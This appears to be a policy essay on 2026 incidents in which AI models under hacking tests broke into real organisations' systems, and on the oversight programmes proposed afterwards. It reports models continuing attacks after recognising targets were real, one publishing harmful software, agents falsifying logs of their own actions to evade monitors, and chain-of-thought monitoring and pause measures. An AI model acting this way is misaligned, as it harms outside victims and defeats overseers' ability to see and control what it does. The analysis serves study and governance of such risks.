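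The people component failed on 27 June, even though staff had a warning and the right explanation for it. A hacking test produces suspicious activity by design, which may have made the alert look normal. The observation from May might have changed their minds if the team that made it had passed it on to the people who handled security alerts. The norm also seems to have been to continue the test unless somebody made a case for stopping it.

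No outside institution was watching the tests. Hugging Face was the first to intervene, containing the attack and reporting it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies connected the attack to the tests when OpenAI's staff found stolen passwords and similar credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

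### One contractor, four companies

On 21 July OpenAI said it was the source of the attack. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed. The earliest case dated from April.

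All six runs involved Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access. They needed only basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords.

Other companies had the same problem. On 5 August Meta said that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reported that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. On 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. In one case, Irregular's fictional company had the same name as a real company, and Gemini guessed a password for the real one, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI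 hacks*. OpenAI's models had also broken into outside systems during Irregular's tests, in incidents separate from the Hugging Face attack.

Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then confirmed the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue. The breaches were therefore a common-cause failure, in which one contractor's open connection defeated containment at four competing developers. The Hugging Face attack had a different cause, because the agents there had to break through a barrier.

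The mistake also weakened a second layer, the models' own judgement. A model has little reason to hold back if its instructions say that everything it can reach is simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing harmful software on a public website would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that the internet was probably fake and published it. Fifteen real systems ran the software during the hour or so before the site's security system removed it.

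An unreleased Anthropic model broke into its target but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. This might mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the cases are "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which says each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause does not make several incidents into one. He is right from the victims' point of view, since each had its own systems to repair. But anyone estimating how often containment fails should not treat the four companies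 as independent evidence.

Spot checks would probably have missed the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone reading 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. Anthropic found them by searching every run in which the model could have reached the internet.

### Better monitoring and containment

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning (training by reward). If the monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI is also separating its test environments so that one breach should not be enough to reach the internet.

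The 30-minute rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop, reversing the presumption that failed on 27 June. Like DNA screening, it will work only if false alarms are rare enough that staff do not start dismissing them to keep research moving.

In its technical report, OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, and warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust. This is defence in depth, but the controls may be hard to keep independent when the monitors and the models have so much in common. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained a successful falsification, though all those it saw were small. A monitor that relies on those records could miss what the agents did, so OpenAI would be safer with a second log that agents cannot alter.

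OpenAI also plans to use its own models to look for weaknesses in its defences. These models can search faster than people, but they may miss the same weaknesses as the models they are meant to contain, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

Anthropic lists several simple measures that might have prevented its incidents. Anthropic or Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before testing, watched the logs during the tests, or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic has promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its contractors. These checks should help, but four developers would still share a weakness if they all kept using the same testing firm. Hiring a second firm would reduce that dependence, provided it did not copy the first firm's set-up.

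### Pauses and disclosure

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause training if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company removed the pledge in February 2026. The removal mattered because a developer that pauses can lose its lead, and a public pledge lets others hold it to account if it doesn't pause.

After the July incidents, both companies stopped some work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to safety and security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold in late August. It said this had come at "significant cost". Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated summary in its database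 of AI incidents, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

The pauses are evidence that AI companies will sometimes make real sacrifices for safety. But these companies paused only after their models had attacked real organisations, and each decided for itself what to stop and for how long. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. By late August the Alabama attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company might behave differently if nobody outside knew about the danger. If an accident would leave no time to learn from the first failure, a pledge to pause before any harm occurs would be more useful than a pause afterwards.

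Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for an industry-wide slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has endorsed the idea. President Trump and the heads of Nvidia and Meta have resisted new regulation, arguing among other things that companies can regulate themselves.

The norm of disclosing failures has a better record. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts in July, and its victims might never have learned of the break-ins. Anthropic then told Irregular, which informed the other affected developers in late July.

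On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm had declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google's case became public six weeks later through a newspaper report. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google had told the three victims but said a public announcement was unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended.

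Google's reasoning is understandable if the main question is whether Gemini stopped, but it overlooks the case's value to others who use the same contractor or run similar tests. If companies report only the failures they consider serious, outsiders will learn too little about the conditions that lead to them.

### Outside investigators and employees

OpenAI let outsiders examine the attack unusually early. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. This was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

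The terms limited what the investigators could examine. OpenAI chose the dates, and the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own response were outside the scope. METR's report therefore explains the agents' behaviour much better than it explains the staff's decision on 27 June. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR says this did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

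METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its judgements during drafting and editing. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows how much investigators concede when a company can refuse to invite them back. American air accident investigators, by contrast, have a legal right to evidence and do not need an airline's permission to publish their findings.

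METR has since urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants deeper investigations of the most serious ones, ideally by independent researchers. That would be a large improvement over letting companies choose which incidents to share, but somebody would still have to decide which ones are serious.

Employees are another source of information. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident after a researcher resigned over safety concerns. The order of events does not show that the resignation led to the disclosure. Resigning can draw attention to a danger, but the company also loses someone worried enough to notice later dangers.

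In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, asked for a way to raise concerns without resigning. They wanted an anonymous channel to company boards, regulators and an independent organisation, and an end to agreements that forbid criticism over safety. California's AI act has since met part of the request. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and it protects employees responsible for managing critical risks if they report a serious danger. An engineer outside that group who noticed such a danger might have less protection.

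### What the law covers

California's act requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Most of the definition involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which followed the Hugging Face attack in July. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is legally unclear whether the attack met that description. If a safety law leaves such cases in doubt, the state may not receive the warnings that come before a disaster.

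On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. But the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release.

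New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model, so a developer might come to treat them as a business expense.

A reporting deadline would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI announced its part within about a day of making the connection. Recognising that something was wrong took weeks. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require monitoring during tests, or independent checks that the monitoring works. Reporting deadlines would be more useful in cases like Google's, where the company already knew about the incident but did not announce it.

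### The White House Accord and the Paris Declaration

Two voluntary agreements followed within four months of the attack. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Nine national leaders, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November. So did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face itself.

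Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed both. Google and Meta, which had disclosed breaches in Irregular's tests, did not sign in Paris, nor did the American and Chinese governments.

The Accord's signatories set dates for auditors and board committees. They also agreed on 3 December to announce by the end of the month how they will introduce controls to stop models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA (2026). The table compares the main commitments.

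| Commitment | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord: form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Six companies | The White House is following progress | No legal penalty |
| Accord: have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Six companies | The auditor, and a board committee that companies "will aim" to convene by the same date | No legal penalty |
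| Paris: develop a common framework for evaluating models and publish non-sensitive results | All signatories | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| Paris: comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories, according to their role | Those authorities and independent evaluators | Whatever national law provides |
| Paris: disclose models' abilities and risks, and be able to shut models down | Signatories that develop frontier models | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Nothing stated |
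| Paris: give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Governments | Nobody named | Nothing stated |

The White House Accord is narrower and easier to check. By February 2027 it should be clear whether each company has an auditor and a board committee, but it will be harder to tell how well they work. Each company hires its own auditor, and the milestones do not include publishing the auditor's findings. An auditor could face the same pressure that METR described, as well as the financial pressure of depending on the company for next year's contract.

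The Paris Declaration covers more of what went wrong in July. It mentions shutdowns during training and internal use, reporting lines that protect researchers, and warnings about serious "AI control incidents". But the signatories only "recognize the value" of better arrangements for sharing those warnings and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Neither agreement provides for verifying what developers do with their AI chips.

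According to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), "no actor", whether a state, company or international organisation, "can solely manage all these risks". This supports cooperation between actors, which is not quite the same as a mixed strategy, because nine governments and nine companies could cooperate closely and still rely on a single kind of safeguard, such as testing models before release.

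Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the voluntary declaration, but that it "will never work" without penalties and regulators to follow up, because earlier voluntary standards had not worked. The February change to Anthropic's policy supports his argument, since a company can remove a promise it wrote for itself.

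The signatories' case rests partly on speed. The declaration calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and verification, and aims to protect the public without holding back research or the use of AI. The Accord's first deadlines came about two months after the companies signed it, whereas inspectors waited six years for the protocol that followed the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme. Voluntary practices can also prepare the way for law, as companies' safety frameworks did in California and Europe. Some smaller AI companies add that heavy regulation would make it harder to compete with the largest developers.

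Both arguments are partly right, but they apply to different commitments. A voluntary promise can work reasonably well when everyone can see whether a company has kept it, such as a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date. A promise to stop when an internal test raises an alert is much weaker, because only the staff may know about the alert and the company would lose time by stopping. Governments could strengthen these promises considerably by requiring auditors to report serious failures to a public authority as well as to the company that pays them.

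## Rival proposals for the mix

Requiring auditors to report to a public authority would close one gap in the oversight of AI. Several larger programmes cover the whole mix of safeguards. Their proponents accept that no single safeguard is enough but disagree about which ones deserve most of the money and power. The rule for splitting a budget cannot resolve this disagreement, because it favours whichever layer is cheapest to improve, and they also disagree about which layer that is.

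### Building defences first

Bostrom advised developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this advice into a principle for governments and research funders, which they called differential technology development. They proposed delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Some protective technologies make a dangerous technology safer, as strong links do for nuclear weapons. Others limit the harm it can do, as vaccines do for pathogens, or replace it, as solar panels replace coal. Even someone who expects every dangerous technology to arrive eventually can try to make the protective ones arrive first.

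In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants defences that also keep power spread out. The label stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He imagines a pandemic in 2042, when air filters are already common, pocket devices detect the virus in a single breath, and any modern clinic can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends within two months, although only about 60% of people follow the basic advice on masks and staying at home.

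Buterin rejects Bostrom's freedom tags because the central authority may itself be the source of danger. He also doubts that slowing technology down can work forever, since whoever cheats most gets ahead.

This programme relies on technology, and it works only if builders can tell in advance which inventions will help defenders more than attackers. That is easy for an air filter but much harder for software that finds security flaws, because defenders can use it to fix the flaws and attackers can use it to exploit them. A country behind a perfect missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Buterin counts brain-computer interfaces as defensive because they could help people communicate their intentions in more detail, but a government could also use them for the kind of surveillance he opposes.

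The programme also depends on norms. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a LessWrong post, objects that people would have to keep building only technologies that meet Buterin's criteria, and keep approving of others who do the same, long after his present followers are dead. Incentives could easily erode that culture.

Buterin takes more seriously the objection that there may be too little time to build the defences. Some AI safety researchers told him that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that is not enough, he would accept a "soft pause", which could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every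 week.

Any one of the three signers could stop the chips by withholding its signature, so if one missed a danger, another could still act. But a single signer's failure could also cause a needless shutdown. If each failed to sign 1% of the time, independently, the chips would stop in about 3% of weeks. Buterin's emergency measure therefore brings back some of the central control he set out to avoid, although it is less intrusive than watching everyone.

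### Many local defences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distrust central control, but they put less faith in new inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), they recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and warned that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse. Narayanan is confident because he expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, as he explained in slides with the same title for a World Bank conference.

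The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that restricting who may have powerful AI is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". If a dangerous model leaks, limits on who may build one no longer help, but a hospital that has secured its computers still has some protection. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, Kapoor also objects on principle that extraordinary measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, burden those who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government.

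Narayanan and Kapoor's programme relies mainly on ordinary institutions, such as regulators and public health agencies, and on many people doing routine work well. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for this. Justifying rules for a few AI companies is easier than getting thousands of organisations to act. But they argue that neglect will force governments into harsher and less effective measures later.

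Events in India illustrate the difficulty. The national cyber agency, CERT-In, announced in autumn 2026 that AI models under test had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential data. According to The New Indian Express's *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, the AI developer had reported the incident in every case, and none of the victims seems to have noticed. The models got in with passwords and similar credentials that staff had left exposed. Local defences failed, but cheap, familiar precautions could have prevented this.

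Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position that September, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. They now call for urgent investment in "AI control", meaning safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do, because they think extra money will achieve more there than in changing the model itself. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

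Narayanan and Kapoor stand by their claim that danger will grow gradually. The agents in the July attack were bad at hiding their traces, and the public learned about them while they were still far from able to cause serious harm. This is a fair description of 2026, but later attacks may be more competent. *AI is not normal technology*, another LessWrong essay, makes the related criticism that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first may still be unlike earlier technologies. But it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

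### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from rivalry between states. They think a country that built superintelligence first might dominate everyone else or lose control of it, so its rivals would have reason to stop it. Their programme has three parts:

- Deterrence: states threaten to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, by corrupting its training runs, for example, or in extreme cases by attacking its data centres.
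- Nonproliferation: governments track AI chips, protect trained models from theft and require safeguards against misuse, to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists.
- Competitiveness: each state strengthens its economy and armed forces with AI and secures its own supply of chips.

They call the first part "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They include the second because they believe attackers often have the advantage. A cure takes much longer to develop than a virus takes to spread, and operators of power and water systems may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years or even decades.

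This plan relies mostly on institutions, namely intelligence services and armed forces. The nuclear comparison makes their task look easier than it is, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable event, while sabotage has to come before the danger appears. An intelligence service must therefore judge whether a rival is using a data centre to train an ordinary product or to make a bid for dominance. Mistaking a product for a bid may start a war, and missing a bid may mean acting too late.

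A preventive attack on a nuclear programme is a closer comparison. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in 2025, and inspectors then lost track of its highly enriched uranium. An attack on AI could leave similar uncertainty, because it can destroy buildings and chips but not every copy of a trained model.

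Hendrycks and colleagues accept that keeping such a standoff stable "could require care". They propose that states build data centres far from cities, make them more transparent to rivals and agree in advance on how they would escalate. They also argue that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, so the danger would remain even if states refused to plan for it. That is a good argument for discussing thresholds with rivals, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A leader who thinks a rival is close to superintelligence may take great risks to get there first.

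### A halt by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, wants governments to agree on a limit before anyone resorts to force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for this purpose. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead, and the main requirements would be demanding:

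- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring.
- Governments must find existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- Inspectors have continuous physical access to those facilities, at least at first.
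- Researchers may not work on making general AI more capable or on anything that would undermine verification. Governments check this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.
- Violators face sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt their work.

The limit of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the level at which the EU requires developers to notify officials. Some existing models exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much. Sixteen H100 chips would need at least about two years to reach the limit, so a small hidden group of chips would be of little use for a forbidden training run.

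Restricting research is the most unusual requirement, and Scher and colleagues say they regret it. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train now would take less than 10²² in just over four years, and inspectors would no longer monitor its training. The alternative to restricting research would be to keep lowering the monitoring threshold until it covered home computers.

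The treaty relies on institutions, supported by chip-tracking technology, and assumes that no government can hide a large project for long. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt this, arguing that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid and that without verification each side would continue in secret. MIRI's researchers answer that a frontier project needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips and that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They admit that a secret state project might still succeed.

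Scher and colleagues' plan is stronger than one based on remote checks alone, because inspectors inside a building do not have to trust what its chips report. But inspectors in Iraq had comparable access only because the country had lost a war, and neither the United States nor China has shown any wish to grant it. They therefore suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty as political support grows.

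They also face Bostrom's worry about world government, since an authority that tracks chips and researchers could abuse its power. They reply that, on the present course, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply supports their case only if a superintelligence would otherwise arrive and obey its owners.

A national ban or pause would be much easier to arrange than an international one but would achieve less. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

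### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks companies to slow AI development, but not to stop training models, so that safety work can keep up. He wrote in response to the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. He proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. The more ambitious steps have less support.

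The first step is for outside evaluators to work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on 12 September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By late November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. The White House Accord's call for external auditors is a smaller demand.

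In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support for the proposal, but companies have not agreed on a common limit. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's nor Musk's statement endorsed the full plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test.

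The third step, cooperation with China and other authoritarian states, has hardly begun, though the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back, according to newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei gives Beijing some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wants China's cooperation while supporting tighter restrictions on the chips it can buy.

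On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation to back up the voluntary steps. Besides embedded evaluators, the legislation would require risk assessments, independent tests, and safety standards that companies must meet before advancing further. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast the AI worked, but it would not limit how much each generation improved on the last.

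Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

This programme uses all four components, but its early safeguards are mostly people and norms. It relies on evaluators to notice problems and on companies to copy one another's good practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He assumes somebody will recognise when a model has become too dangerous, and that the company will then stop. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for either assumption. He also thinks companies could game the risk assessments and that the tests may have no real consequences.

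Amodei proposes legislation in answer to the charge that companies will not restrain themselves. He wants the rules to be a minimum that individual states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because it might let authoritarian countries get ahead and would delay AI's benefits. His company is also preparing to sell shares to the public and earns its money from the models he wants to slow down. This conflict of interest is a good reason for somebody else to decide how fast AI is developed, though it does not make his argument wrong.

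In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, distinguish between preparing to slow AI self-improvement and actually slowing it. The case for pacing assumes that companies are close to automating AI research, that automating it would be dangerous, and that slowing down would help. Fist and Khan consider these assumptions uncertain and recommend taking measures now that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

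### The programmes compared

| Programme | People | Norms | Institutions | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology | Inventors who choose protective work | Approval for building defences, not weapons | Liability; an emergency pause | Main component: vaccines, air filters, secure software |
| Resilience | Security and health staff in many organisations | Routine care within companies | Main component: ordinary regulation and liability | Controls on AI agents; local defences |
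| Deterrence | Leaders and analysts who judge rivals' aims | Shared limits on what invites sabotage | Main component: intelligence services, armed forces, export controls | Cyberweapons; chip tracking |
| International halt | Inspectors, whistleblowers | Wide agreement that superintelligence is too dangerous | Main component: a treaty with inspections and sanctions | Monitoring of chips |
| Paced development | Main component at first: embedded evaluators | Companies copying good practice | Proposed laws and waiting periods | Model tests; alignment research |

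Deterrence and the halt both rely on keeping track of chips, and under both, states threaten to disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort. The main difference is that under the halt, states first agree on a rule and let inspectors check compliance.

### From resilience to a halt

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI's researchers about almost every policy. Much of the dispute depends on how fast dangerous abilities spread compared with defences. If training a model capable of large cyberattacks costs $100 million today, and better methods cut that cost by two-thirds each year while chip prices stay the same, it would cost about $1.2 million after four years and about $15,000 after eight.

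If hospitals and power companies can secure their systems within three years, resilience should protect them before most criminals can afford such a model. If they need five, a slowdown of a year or two might give them enough time. If they need fifteen, a short slowdown will not help much, which is a strong reason to favor a halt while only a few companies can build the model. A later halt would be harder to enforce because there would be more chips and developers to monitor.

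Theft could eliminate the four or eight years, since a thief who copies a trained model avoids paying to train it. The speed of spread also matters less if the first danger comes from a developer's own model, as it did in July. Control inside the company is then more urgent than any external defence.

A reader who expects defences to fall behind the threats still has to decide whether anyone can verify a halt. If a government could hide a large project for years, a treaty would mainly restrain the governments that honour it. Deterrence would not solve this problem, because a state has to find a secret project before it can sabotage it, and spies usually have less access than inspectors. Spies do sometimes learn what inspectors cannot, as the British did when Vladimir Pasechnik defected. But someone who thinks neither can find secret projects should put more money into defences, which help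 even when nobody knows who will attack.

Trust in central authority also affects the choice. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan because officials could misuse their power over AI. Anyone who shares that fear will want local defences or an arrangement like Buterin's three signatures. But a reader who trusts officials very little may still prefer them to a few unelected company executives.

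Of the three beliefs, the belief about the speed of spread has the clearest effect. Narayanan and Kapoor's admission about hacking concerned a closely related issue, and they now describe standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier". They did not join MIRI in calling for a halt, because they think control can keep up if companies invest enough in it.
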